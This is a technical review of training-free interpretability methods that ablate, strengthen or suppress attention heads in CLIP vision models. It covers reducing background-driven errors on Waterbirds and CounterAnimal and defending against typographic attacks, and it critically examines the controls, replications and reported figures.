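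Ablating neurons to reduce gender bias has had mixed results. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared their own autoencoder with a method that finds attribute-specific neurons in CLIP's existing layers. They used neutral phrases to search for faces and measured how far the top 1,000 results were from gender balance. The neuron method lowered this skew from 31.5 to 23.5 for phrases about occupations but raised it from 23.2 to 26.0 for phrases about activities. Removing autoencoder features from the image encoder lowered it to 20.4 and 17.2, respectively.

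Applying text labels to larger parts of a model has helped on Waterbirds. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports that mean-ablating ten components associated with location but not with birds raised worst-group accuracy in every model tested.

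## Ablating location heads on Waterbirds

Gandelsman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in the 2023 paper that introduced TextSpan. They read the TextSpan sentences for each late head and labeled its role by hand. They then mean-ablated the direct contributions of every head they had labeled "geolocation" (countries and regions) or "image-location" (types of place) and remeasured zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result.

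| Model | Worst group, unaltered | Worst group, random heads ablated | Worst group, location heads ablated | Average, unaltered | Average, location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 84.2% |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 77.0% | 84.1% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 25.2 percentage points in ViT-L-14, 11.9 in ViT-B-16 and 6.1 in ViT-H-14, without any training. Average accuracy also rose, by 7 to 11 points.

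The two averages for ViT-B-16 are probably wrong. Weighting this model's accuracy in each group by the group's number of test images gives an average of 71.7% before the ablation and 77.0% after. The same calculation reproduces the published averages for the other two models to within 0.1 points.

### How much of the gain depends on the labels

In ViT-L-14, ablating the location heads raised worst-group accuracy by about 25 points, compared with 10.0 points for the best set of random heads. In ViT-B-16, ablating the location heads raised it by 11.9 points, 5.2 more than the best random set. In ViT-H-14, even the best random set did slightly worse than the unaltered model.

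The best of five trials is a harder control to beat than their average. In a similar control on ViT-L-14, Gentile and colleagues removed as many writing directions as their own method does, but chose them at random. Worst-group accuracy fell from 47.9% to 45.1% on average over five runs. Removing scattered directions is different from removing whole heads, but the result suggests that random removal doesn't usually help.

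Still, beating five random sets is weak evidence by itself, because location heads that were no better than a random set would come first among the six sets one time in six. The 15-point gap in ViT-L-14 is more convincing, although it's hard to say how unusual it is without knowing how much the five trials varied.

A random set could help because it happens to include a location head. It could also push every image towards "landbird", which would help the worst group in ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14 but not in ViT-H-14, where that group consists of waterbirds. Lin and colleagues suggest more generally that some heads make CLIP's image vectors worse, so suppressing them improves performance.

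Gandelsman and colleagues don't say which layers the random heads came from. If they drew them from all 384 heads of ViT-L-14, a set of ten would contain fewer than two heads from the last four layers on average, and about one set in six would contain none. Ablating such a set would change accuracy very little, because earlier heads have almost no direct effect on it.

A control matched by layer would ablate as many random heads in each layer as there are location heads. This would show whether the labels matter or whether removing any group of late heads has a similar effect. Ideally, the random sets would exclude the location heads but affect the choice between "landbird" and "waterbird" about as strongly as they do, since ablating heads that barely affect this choice can't help or hurt much.

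### Results for the four groups

The next table gives the accuracy in each group before and after ablating the location heads.

| Group | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 96.1% → 94.3% | 94.8% → 94.9% | 96.4% → 98.0% |
| Landbird on water | 45.6% → 57.5% | 47.7% → 72.9% | 71.0% → 87.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5% → 81.6% | 66.2% → 77.8% | 37.2% → 43.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 86.1% → 80.5% | 93.1% → 92.1% | 69.8% → 62.3% |

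All the large gains are in the two groups where the bird and the background conflict. Accuracy fell in every model for waterbirds on water, by 1.0 point in ViT-L-14, 5.6 in ViT-B-16 and 7.5 in ViT-H-14. These losses are about 6, 36 and 48 of the group's 642 images, so the one in ViT-L-14 could be noise.

The ablation roughly halved the effect of the background in ViT-L-14. Moving landbirds from land to water now raised the share that CLIP classified as waterbirds by 22 points instead of 47. For waterbirds, the increase was 14 points instead of 27. Some background information therefore remains in the image vector, perhaps in heads with mixed roles.

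The results for ViT-B-16 were less consistent. After the ablation, the background no longer made much difference to accuracy on waterbirds, which was 80.5% on water and 81.6% on land. But landbirds were still 37 percentage points more likely to be misclassified as waterbirds on water than on land, down from 51.

The gain in average accuracy depends on how often birds appear against an unusual background. If the test images had the same group proportions as the training images, the average for ViT-L-14 would rise only from 92.3% to 93.2%. For ViT-H-14 it would barely change, and for ViT-B-16 it would fall from 91.6% to 89.7%. Someone who expects mostly birds on their usual backgrounds might therefore prefer the unaltered ViT-B-16, unless errors on the rare combinations are especially serious.

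### Why the ablation corrects some images and spoils others

Let an image's margin be its score for "landbird" minus its score for "waterbird". CLIP predicts "landbird" if the margin is positive and "waterbird" if negative. Since each score is a sum over parts of the network, the margin is too. The following table uses made-up numbers and divides the network into heads that respond to the bird, heads that respond to the location, and everything else.

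| Image | Bird heads | Location heads | Rest | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | +0.05 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.02 (wrong) | +0.05 (right) |
| Waterbird on land | −0.05 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.02 (wrong) | −0.05 (right) |
| Unusual waterbird on water | +0.01 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.06 (right) | +0.01 (wrong) |

Suppose the location heads contribute −0.08 for every water scene and +0.06 for every land scene. Half the test images show water and half show land, so the average contribution is −0.01. Mean-ablation replaces the heads' contribution for every image with this average.

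For the landbird on water, the bird heads favour the correct class, but the water background outweighs them. Ablating the location heads changes their contribution from −0.08 to −0.01, so the margin becomes 0.05 − 0.01 + 0.01 = +0.05. The margin for the waterbird on land increases in the same way.

The last bird looks slightly more like a landbird, perhaps because it is small or partly hidden. CLIP originally got this image right only because of the water. Without the water cue, the margin becomes 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 = +0.01, and CLIP misclassifies the image. Removing a cue will always turn some correct answers of this kind into errors, and more of them in a model that recognises the birds less reliably.

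This probably explains part of the difference between the models, but ViT-H-14 is also biased towards "landbird" whatever the background. Even on water, the unaltered model misses 30% of the waterbirds. After the ablation, its average accuracy over the two backgrounds went from 53.5% to 52.8% for waterbirds and from 83.7% to about 93% for landbirds. If the ablation had removed the effect of the background and changed nothing else, the model would have scored roughly 53% on waterbirds with either background. Worst-group accuracy could not have risen much further without a separate correction, such as adding a constant to every image's "waterbird" score. Choosing that constant would require some labelled images.

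The average that replaces a head's output can also bias CLIP toward one class in this way. Gandelsman and colleagues used averages over ImageNet for their tests on ImageNet but don't specify which images they averaged for Waterbirds. In the example, suppose the location heads' average over ImageNet were +0.02. Using it instead of −0.01 would raise every margin after the ablation by 0.03. CLIP would then classify more birds as landbirds, including some waterbirds with small negative margins. ViT-H-14 became more accurate for landbirds on both backgrounds and slightly less accurate for waterbirds overall, which would fit such a shift but doesn't prove it.

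### Which heads count as location heads

The paper doesn't list the heads that Gandelsman and colleagues ablated. It does give the first five TextSpan sentences for every late head of ViT-L-14, so one can make a similar selection. For ten heads, all or nearly all of these sentences describe places:

- Layer 20: heads 6 and 8
- Layer 21: heads 1, 11 and 13
- Layer 22: heads 2, 12 and 13
- Layer 23: heads 3 and 6

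Several other heads are open to interpretation. L20.H0, L20.H1 and L21.H14 each have three sentences about countries or regions and two about other things. The list for L21.H8 includes a coffee shop, a music store and a home library, but also a news anchor and a family picnic. Yeo and colleagues object that different people may classify such lists differently and that the work increases with the number of heads. The printed lists cover only ViT-L-14, so readers can't judge the choices for the other two models.

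Even a clear location label doesn't show whether a head distinguishes water from land. Four of the five sentences for L22.H2 concern city parks, homes, subway stations and streets, and only the last mentions a lake. The label was useful anyway. When Yeo and colleagues had ViT-L-14 classify the background of the Waterbirds images instead of the bird, L22.H2 contributed more than any other head.

An annotator could also make the opposite mistake with L23.H5. This head is about nature, and its list contains no named place or type of building. But the first two sentences in the list, "Intertwined tree branches" and "Flowing water bodies", nearly describe the two kinds of background in Waterbirds. An annotator looking for "location" might keep this head, while one looking for "anything that could separate a forest from a lake" would probably remove it.

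This suggests writing down the criterion before looking at any accuracies. Otherwise, the annotator could try several plausible selections and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy, which would overstate the result. It would also help to have several people label the heads independently and to report the accuracy for each selection.

### Repeating the experiment

Two later papers repeated the ablation of hand-labelled heads as a baseline for their own methods. All models in the table are OpenCLIP models.

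| Source | Model | Worst group | Gain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | ViT-L-14 | 47.7% → 72.9% | 25.2 | 73.1% → 84.2% |
| Gentile and colleagues | ViT-L-14 | 47.9% → 68.0% | 20.1 | 73.5% → 81.8% |
| Yeo and colleagues | ViT-L-14 | 44.5% → 61.8% | 17.3 | 72.3% → 78.5% |
| Gandelsman and colleagues | ViT-B-16 | 45.6% → 57.5% | 11.9 | 76.7% → 83.8% |
| Yeo and colleagues | ViT-B-16 | 49.7% → 62.3% | 12.6 | 72.1% → 76.7% |
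| Gandelsman and colleagues | ViT-H-14 | 37.2% → 43.3% | 6.1 | 77.0% → 84.1% |
| Yeo and colleagues | ViT-H-14 | 50.3% → 58.7% | 8.4 | 69.5% → 71.5% |

The ablation raised worst-group accuracy every time, and ViT-L-14 gained the most in each comparison. But its gain varies from 17 points to the 25 originally reported. For ViT-B-16, the averages from Yeo and colleagues are close to the 71.7% and 77.0% calculated from the original group accuracies, which supports the view that the original paper's averages for that model are wrong.

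Differences in the software or the test images are unlikely to explain much, because Yeo and colleagues adapted the original code and used a public download of Waterbirds, whose test set has the same 5,794 images.

The choice of heads is a more likely explanation. If each team labelled the heads from scratch, they may have ablated different ones. But this can't explain the differences between the unaltered models, since no heads had been ablated in those.

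The class sentences are a plausible cause of these differences. Yeo and colleagues used the template "A photo of a [class]". Gandelsman and colleagues give "An image of a {class}" as an example of a template but don't say which sentences they used for Waterbirds. The margin is the inner product of the image vector with the difference between the two class vectors, so a new template can change how much every head contributes to it. Part of that change is the same for all images and shifts CLIP's predictions towards one class.

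The unaltered ViT-H-14 appears to lean towards "waterbird" in the rerun, where its worst-group accuracy is 13 points higher but its average is 7.5 points lower. Such a lean could explain both changes, since it would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land and lower it on landbirds, which make up 78% of the test images. Testing the same heads with several templates would show how much the gain from ablation depends on the wording.

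The class names may be part of the problem. "Waterbird" contains the word "water", so its text vector is probably closer to lakes and beaches than a species name's vector would be. One could check this by having CLIP choose among species, such as "albatross" and "woodpecker", and then labeling the chosen species "waterbird" or "landbird". If the background then mattered much less, some of the error would come from the text vectors and not from how the image encoder represents birds.

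The type of ablation may also differ. Gentile and colleagues set the heads to zero, while the original paper is inconsistent about which type it uses. In the example above, zeroing would replace −0.08 with 0 instead of −0.01, which would move all images another 0.01 towards "landbird".

Yeo and colleagues found that the choice between zero and mean ablation made no difference, but they tested it on the heads that their automatic method selects, and in ViT-L-14 it selects only one spurious head. With ten or more heads, the averages could add up to a larger shift. The choice can matter in other models. The forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a case in the language model Gemma 2 2B where the two types of ablation implicated different heads.

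Gandelsman and colleagues changed only the heads' direct effects. Gentile and colleagues edit the weights when they remove individual directions, so later layers receive altered input. If they removed whole heads the same way, their 68.0% includes indirect effects, and their experiment isn't a strict replication of the original.

### A test with a thousand classes

Yeo and colleagues also tried hand-labelled ablation on CounterAnimal, a dataset of animals from 45 ImageNet classes. Its easy part shows animals in their usual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and its hard part shows them in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

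Here the ablation lowered CLIP's accuracy on the hard part of Waterbirds from 54.8% to 52.6% in ViT-B-16, from 66.1% to 62.5% in ViT-L-14 and from 72.7% to 71.4% in ViT-H-14. Accuracy on these images should have risen the most if the location heads had only caused errors.

One reason may be that even an unusual background makes many of the 1,000 classes unlikely. Grass is a poor clue that an animal is a polar bear, but it is still evidence against a toaster or a submarine. In the Waterbirds test set, however, the background doesn't help distinguish the two classes. The location heads may also carry some information about the animals themselves, which matters more for telling similar species apart than for separating waterbirds from landbirds.

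Yeo and colleagues add that ablating heads for the background erases information about the background from CLIP's image vectors. That is harmless when the only task is to classify birds, but it would be a drawback for someone who uses the same vectors to search for photographs of beaches.

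## Choosing heads without reading labels by hand

Picking heads from their TextSpan lists takes judgement, and it can miss a head that causes errors if its labels don't suggest that it does. Researchers have tried several automatic methods. One compares the heads behind CLIP's mistakes with those behind its correct answers, another has a language model rate the labels, and a third removes heads when doing so improves a performance score.

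### Finding heads from CLIP's mistakes

Locate-Then-Correct, a method from Yeo and colleagues, uses only images whose background conflicts with the class, which in Waterbirds means landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. If CLIP misclassifies such an image, the background probably influenced the prediction more than the bird did, and the reverse is probably true if CLIP gets it right. When the bird and background match, both push the prediction toward the same class, so it is hard to tell which heads respond to the bird and which to the background.

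The search has four steps:

1. For each image, calculate how much each head adds to the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class.
2. Record the one head that did most to produce CLIP's prediction.
3. Calculate how often each head comes first among the misclassified images, and subtract how often it comes first among the correctly classified ones.
4. Call a head spurious if this difference is above a threshold, and a class head if it is equally far below zero. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of heads that came first at least once.

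Here is an example with made-up shares for three heads:

| Head | First among errors | First among correct predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | +60 points |
| B | 10% | 60% | −50 points |
| C | 20% | 30% | −10 points |

The threshold is one third, or 33 points. Head A is therefore spurious, head B is a class head, and the method leaves head C alone.

The paper's formulas are unclear about step 2. They measure contributions to the correct class even when CLIP chose the other class. If they are taken literally, the top head for a misclassified image would be the one that contributed most to the correct class, but the method makes sense only if it is the one that contributed most to the wrong class.

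Locate-Then-Correct then mean-ablates the spurious heads and strengthens the class heads. For the strengthening, GPT-4o lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds as pairs of short phrases. Subtracting one phrase's text vector from the other's and scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction u. The method changes a class head's contribution c to

c + (c · u) u

This doubles the part of c that lies along u and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if u is (1, 0), a contribution of (0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.6, 0.1). The method repeats this for every pair of phrases. It doesn't require the right answer for an image, because it amplifies whatever the head already contributed.

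GPT-4o is prompted for "true visual differences", but the paper's example pair is "water background" and "land background", which may be a mistake. If GPT-4o did return such a pair, the method would strengthen the cue it is meant to suppress.

### Which labels the search needs

The search needs a class label and a background label for each image in a sample, to find the images whose background conflicts with their class and CLIP's errors among them. Yeo and colleagues call their sample a validation set, but it has 4,795 images, the same number as the Waterbirds training set. Only 240 of them have conflicting backgrounds. In the best case, a fifth of the labels was enough to find the right heads, though ViT-B-16 needed more than the larger models.

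They also had CLIP guess the backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy with the guessed backgrounds was 75.5% in ViT-L-14 and 73.7% in ViT-H-14, slightly above the results with true background labels (74.6% and 71.3%). In ViT-B-16 it was much lower, 61.8% instead of 73.3%. This version of the search still needs class labels to determine which predictions are wrong.

Another test compared all errors with all correct predictions, not just those on conflicting images. This selected the same heads in ViT-L-14 and lowered accuracy by only two points in ViT-H-14. In ViT-B-16, however, the search wrongly identified spurious heads as class heads, and worst-group accuracy fell to 15%. Background labels therefore seem to matter most for the smallest model.

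### How much of the gain comes from removal

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for each half of the method.

| Intervention | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Ablating spurious heads only | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Strengthening class heads only | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

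In ViT-L-14, the full method gains 30.1 percentage points, mostly from strengthening the right heads. Ablation gains 7.3 points on its own but only 1.7 when added to strengthening, so it accounts for 6% to 24% of the improvement, depending on which step is counted first. Its share is larger in ViT-B-16 (25% to 54%) and very uncertain in ViT-H-14 (8% to 49%).

The made-up margins from the Waterbirds section help explain why amplification works. Doubling the bird heads' contribution for the landbird on water raises the margin from −0.02 to +0.03, which corrects the error. For the unusual waterbird on water, the margin only moves from −0.06 to −0.05, so CLIP still classifies it correctly, whereas ablating the location heads made CLIP misclassify it. Amplification keeps the background information for images where the bird is hard to recognise.

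The choice of heads clearly matters for the strengthening step. Doubling every contribution for the landbird would change the margin from −0.02 to −0.04, so the image would still be misclassified. Similarly, when Yeo and colleagues applied the same strengthening to the whole image vector in ViT-L-14, worst-group accuracy was 45.2%, almost the same as without any intervention.

The random control is less informative about ablation because it randomises both steps at once. Strengthening a location head by mistake would make the background count for more, which alone could push accuracy far below the unaltered model's. No control ablates random heads without also strengthening some, so the 15.2% is weak evidence about whether the method picked the right heads to remove.

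The same team's hand-labelled ablation is a better comparison for removal. The automatic choice is about as good in ViT-B-16 and slightly better in ViT-H-14, but ten points worse in ViT-L-14 (51.8% against 61.8%). There it removes a single head, L23.H14, while hand labelling selects around ten. Locate-Then-Correct saves work in choosing heads to ablate, but it isn't reliably more effective.

### Editing the whole vector, or training a classifier

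Two of the other methods in the comparison don't use the internals of the image encoder. Roboshot uses a language model to list helpful and misleading features, then amplifies the helpful directions in the whole image vector and removes the misleading ones. Ortho-Cali instead changes the text vectors so that those for sentences about the same class with different backgrounds are closer together. The table again shows worst-group accuracy.

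| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roboshot | 57.5% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1% | 73.3% | 18.1% |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| JTT (trained) | 72.3% | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| JTT with Locate-Then-Correct | 86.4% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

In ViT-L-14, Locate-Then-Correct leads Ortho-Cali by only 1.3 points. Across three sets of phrases for the strengthening step, Locate-Then-Correct scored 74.4% with a standard deviation of 2.9, so the lead could easily be due to the choice of phrases. Its lead in average accuracy is more convincing, at 84.1% against 78.6%. Locate-Then-Correct also improves all three models, while Ortho-Cali fails badly in ViT-H-14.

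Training a classifier on CLIP's image vectors works better still. JTT (Just Train Twice) normally trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. Yeo and colleagues skipped the first round and instead used CLIP to find images that seemed to have a conflicting background, then gave those images extra weight. For ViT-L-14, each one counted 100 times. The resulting classifier, a small network, reached 81.6% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 62.5% for an ordinary classifier without the extra weight. On ViT-B-16, the ordinary classifier did worse than CLIP used without a trained classifier.

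Applying Locate-Then-Correct to the image vectors after this training raised worst-group accuracy by another 8.0 points in ViT-L-14 and 14.1 in ViT-B-16. Someone with enough labelled images to train a classifier can still benefit from editing heads. But if the goal is only to classify birds accurately, there is little reason to edit heads instead of training.

### CounterAnimal

Locate-Then-Correct was the only method in the comparison that didn't lower accuracy on the hard part of CounterAnimal, the photographs of animals in unusual surroundings. In ViT-L-14, accuracy started at 66.1%. Hand-labelled ablation lowered it to 62.5%, Ortho-Cali to 60.0% and Roboshot to 65.8%, while Locate-Then-Correct raised it to 66.3%. Locate-Then-Correct also raised accuracy by 0.4 points in ViT-B-16 and 1.1 points in ViT-H-14.

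These improvements are small, since 0.2 points on 5,926 images is about 12 photographs. The lack of harm is more interesting, because the method reused the spurious heads found on Waterbirds without a new search. Removing one head from ViT-L-14 presumably destroys much less useful information than removing every head with a location label.

The strengthening step is harder to transfer because, with 1,000 classes, it isn't obvious which two to contrast. Yeo and colleagues used the easy part of the dataset to find the class that CLIP most often confuses with each of the 45 animals. For a new image, CLIP makes a first prediction, and the method looks up the matching pair (polar bear and arctic fox, for example) and strengthens the features that distinguish them. CLIP can still predict any of the 1,000 classes, but the procedure uses some advance information about which animals will appear. Roboshot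 and Ortho-Cali used the same information. Without separate results for the two steps, we can't tell whether removing the spurious heads contributed to the gains.

### Background or its association with the bird

The heads that explain CLIP's errors on Waterbirds are not the ones that best recognise the background. When Yeo and colleagues had CLIP classify the background instead of the bird, a different head came first in every model:

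| Model | Top head for errors about birds | Top head for recognising the background |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | L10.H10 | L11.H6 |
| ViT-L-14 | L23.H14 | L22.H2 |
| ViT-H-14 | L30.H11 | L28.H11 |

They conclude that the heads in the middle column encode the association between background and bird class, not the background itself. Their evidence comes from three kinds of test:

- **Ablation.** Removing the background heads made CLIP much worse at classifying backgrounds, while removing the supposed association heads had a far smaller effect. Removing the association heads also did little damage when CLIP had to name the bird and background together, as in "A photo of a landbird on ocean".
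- **Words.** The researchers generated a caption for each image and estimated how much each word raised the score from a given set of heads. For the background heads in ViT-L-14, the top words were "forest", "bamboo" and "beach". For the association head, they included "beak", "warbler" and "gull" but also "bamboo", "lake" and "forest".
- **Heat maps.** The association heads responded to both the bird and its surroundings, and their maps were noisier than those of the other heads.

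This shows that the selected heads carry information about both birds and backgrounds. It is weaker evidence of an association between the two. A head that writes one vector for the bird and another for the background, with no link between them, would also have words for both and a heat map that covers both. The small drops after ablation could mean that other heads supply the same information.

Waterbirds would allow a more direct test because its images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. One could paste the same landbird and waterbird onto both a lake and a forest, then compare the head's contributions for the four images. If the head only adds separate information about the bird and the background, swapping the bird should change its output by about the same vector on both backgrounds. If the two changes clearly differ, the head responds to the combination of bird and background.

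Whatever these heads encode, someone choosing by hand could miss them because of their TextSpan lists. The sentences for L23.H14 are about dogs, soaring birds, swimming fish, bikes and boats, but not places. Even a background head can have an unhelpful list. The list for L28.H11 in ViT-H-14 combines bamboo, a baby, Italian vineyards, blurred boundaries and soap bubbles, which makes sense only to someone who remembers that many land scenes in Waterbirds show bamboo forest.

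### Letting a language model choose directions

SITH labels individual writing directions, so researchers can remove part of a head and keep the rest. The late layers of ViT-L-14 have 4,096 directions, too many for a person to read. Gentile and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5-mini the five concepts for each direction and had it rate, from 1 to 5, how closely they relate to background or location. They then set the singular value of every direction rated 3 or higher to zero, which stops the head from writing along that direction.

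| Removed from ViT-L-14 | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 73.5% |
| The same number of random directions | 45.1% | 72.0% |
| Whole heads with location labels | 68.0% | 81.8% |
| Directions with background labels | 70.6% | 82.7% |

The random control is fair because it removes the same number of directions and does nothing else. The labels are clearly useful, since they account for a gain of 22.7 points, while random removal lowers accuracy. Removing directions instead of whole heads adds 2.6 points, which is suggestive but small for a single dataset. A test on CounterAnimal would be more revealing, because if whole heads carry information about the animals as well as the background, removing only the background directions should do less harm there.

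This procedure uses no Waterbirds images, so nobody can accidentally tune the selection to the test. But this also means it has no averages to substitute for what it removes, so it has the drawbacks of zero-ablation. The cut-off of 3 is another arbitrary choice, and it would help to know how accuracy changes with a cut-off of 2 or 4.

Locate-Then-Correct has the higher final accuracy, 74.6%, but most of its gain comes from strengthening class heads. In ViT-L-14, removal alone adds 22.7 points with SITH's directions and 7.3 with the heads that Locate-Then-Correct selects. The baselines differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. Nobody seems to have combined SITH's removal with strengthened class heads.

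### Keeping whatever removal improves a score

One can also choose heads by measuring how suppressing each one affects performance, without interpreting them. Lin and colleagues suppressed the heads of a Chinese CLIP model one at a time. Average recall in image search fell by 3.7 points in the worst case, but it rose slightly for many other heads. They then suppressed all the heads whose individual suppression had raised recall.

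Recall rose from 79.9% to 82.5% on the 1,000 images used for the selection, and from 81.1% to 82.6% on separate test images. The 1.5-point gain on the test images shows that the selection also helps on new images, although part of the 2.6-point gain on the selection images was probably luck. Many heads changed recall by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise with so few images.

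Testing heads one at a time misses interactions between them, such as two heads carrying the same useful information. The main method of Lin and colleagues therefore searches for a whole set of heads to suppress. One version uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best sets so far. The other learns one number per head that controls how strongly to suppress it. On the same test images, the genetic algorithm reached 83.8% and the learned version 84.3%. In English CLIP models, the genetic algorithm suppressed between 31% and 40% of all heads and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 points when its selection data included ImageNet examples.

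The search can remove abilities that the score doesn't measure, because a head may look harmful only because the selection images don't test what it does. Those images were everyday photographs. On pictures of program code, which ViT-B-16 already handled poorly, the share of texts for which it ranked the right image first fell from 27.7% to 20.3% after the genetic search.

For the same reason, this rule is unlikely to fix the error on Waterbirds. Captions often mention the setting, so a head that recognises beaches helps match photographs with their captions, and a search based on retrieval would tend to keep it. Worst-group accuracy could be the score instead, but computing it would require labels for both class and background.

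### What each rule needs

| Selection rule | Does the user have to name the cue? | Data for the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Reading TextSpan lists | Yes | Unlabelled images, to compute the lists |
| Locate-Then-Correct | Yes, to find conflicting images | Task images with class and background labels |
| Rating SITH's directions | Yes | Weights, plus an average over unlabelled images |
| Retrieval score | No | About 1,000 captioned images |

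Apart from that average, SITH needs only weights to find its directions, but you can't tell from the weights which directions are harmful. GPT-5-mini could select directions only because the researchers already knew that the background was the problem.

Methods that remove other parts have similar requirements. The sparse-autoencoder method of Joseph and colleagues also needs background labels. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) split the whole image vector of a ViT-B-32 into 50 concepts and removed those that text descriptions linked to the background. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.1% to 60.7%.

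A cue that nobody has thought of is harder to handle. The version of Locate-Then-Correct that compares all errors with all correct predictions comes closest to a solution, because it needs only class labels. In ViT-L-14 it found the same heads as the version with background labels, and one could then read those heads' labels to learn what misled the model. But it failed in ViT-B-16, so one would have to check the result on images where the suspected cue points to the wrong class.

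## Finding and suppressing heads that read written text

Text in an image can mislead CLIP, just as backgrounds can. If a note with the word "taxi" is next to a clock, CLIP may classify the picture as a taxi. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The weakness probably comes from training on captions, which often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the error with 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. CLIP had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. For comparison, they made one version with the writing covered in the note's colour and another with the word added back in a computer font. Across 99 models that match images with text, the handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average.

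| Model and training data | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| ViT-g-14, LAION-2B | 99.1% | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| ViT-bigG-14, LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |

OpenAI's ViT-L-14 chose the handwritten word over the object in about 60% of the photographs. Training data seem to matter more than model size, and larger models don't reliably make this error less often. Ten ViT-B-16 models trained on different data had accuracies between 68.4% and 91.8% on the handwritten notes. Training on the unfiltered CommonPool dataset gave 88.7%, but training on only the CommonPool image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model rated most similar gave 71.2%. Such a filter probably favours images that have their caption written in them.

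In a simulation from *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026), misleading labels caused a household robot to pick up and deliver the wrong object.

### Scoring heads by their attention to text

Text is easier to trace than a background because a researcher can add a word to any image and know which patches contain it. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) began by using this to find the layers where CLIP processes text. They added words to pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the word from the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Attention blocks added the information about the word and MLP blocks tended to remove some of it, so the rest of the method considers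 only attention heads.

To score the heads, they placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated the following fraction for each head and photograph:

(class token's attention to text patches) / (class token's attention to all patches)

They then ranked the heads by the sum over all photographs. Because the text was always in the same place, a head that attends to the bottom of every image would also rank highly.

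A second stage should filter out such heads. It goes down the ranking and selects a head if suppressing it, together with those already selected, raises accuracy on images with misleading words. The search stops when accuracy on ordinary images falls by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row that don't help. This stage requires class labels. Hufe and colleagues used the ImageNet-100 training images, about 1,000 per class, but report that a much smaller random subset yields nearly the same heads.

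Dyslexify suppresses a head by zeroing its contribution to the class token. Later layers then process the altered token, so the results include indirect effects, unlike the results of the Waterbirds ablation by Gandelsman and colleagues.

The highest-scoring head in ViT-B, L6.H5, attends more to the image patches and less to the class token when an image contains text. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs had the same effect, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright tags.

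### Scoring heads by what they take from the text

A head that attends to a word doesn't necessarily pass on information about it, because the head's output also depends on what it takes from each patch. Liu, Ye and colleagues therefore score heads by attribution in two 2026 papers, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July) and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November).

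Take some direction u in a head's output. Let α(i) be the head's attention weight for token i and V(i) the amount that this token would contribute along u if it had all the attention. The head's total output along u is F = Σ α(i) V(i). Raising the attention to token i slightly changes this output in proportion to

α(i) × (V(i) − F)

A positive value means the token supports the direction more than the head's average input does. The text attribution score is the average of the positive values over the text patches, divided by the sum of that average and the same average over all other patches. It runs from 0 (no support from text) to 1 (support only from text).

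Here is a made-up head with three tokens, for which F is 1.4:

| Token | Attention | V | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.2 | 0 | not counted |
| Patch with a word | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × (1 − 1.4) = −0.20 |
| Patch with an object | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 × (3 − 1.4) = 0.48 |

The patches get 0.8 of the attention, including 0.5 on the word, so Dyslexify's fraction is 0.5/0.8, or about 63%. The text attribution score is 0 because only the object supports this direction.

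Liu and colleagues use random directions, 16 for each dimension of the head's output, and average the scores. The few directions that happen to match a concept such as written text have little influence on this average, although Liu and colleagues compare the method to a lottery for such matches. For a random direction, the expected positive part of V(i) − F is proportional to the distance between the token's vector and the head's output. The method therefore roughly measures attention multiplied by that distance, which would explain why different random draws gave almost the same results in most tests.

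The search covers the last fifth of the layers and by default selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. It needs 1,280 unlabelled images with a word added along one edge and takes 14 seconds for ViT-L-14. A small calibration set can replace the default threshold.

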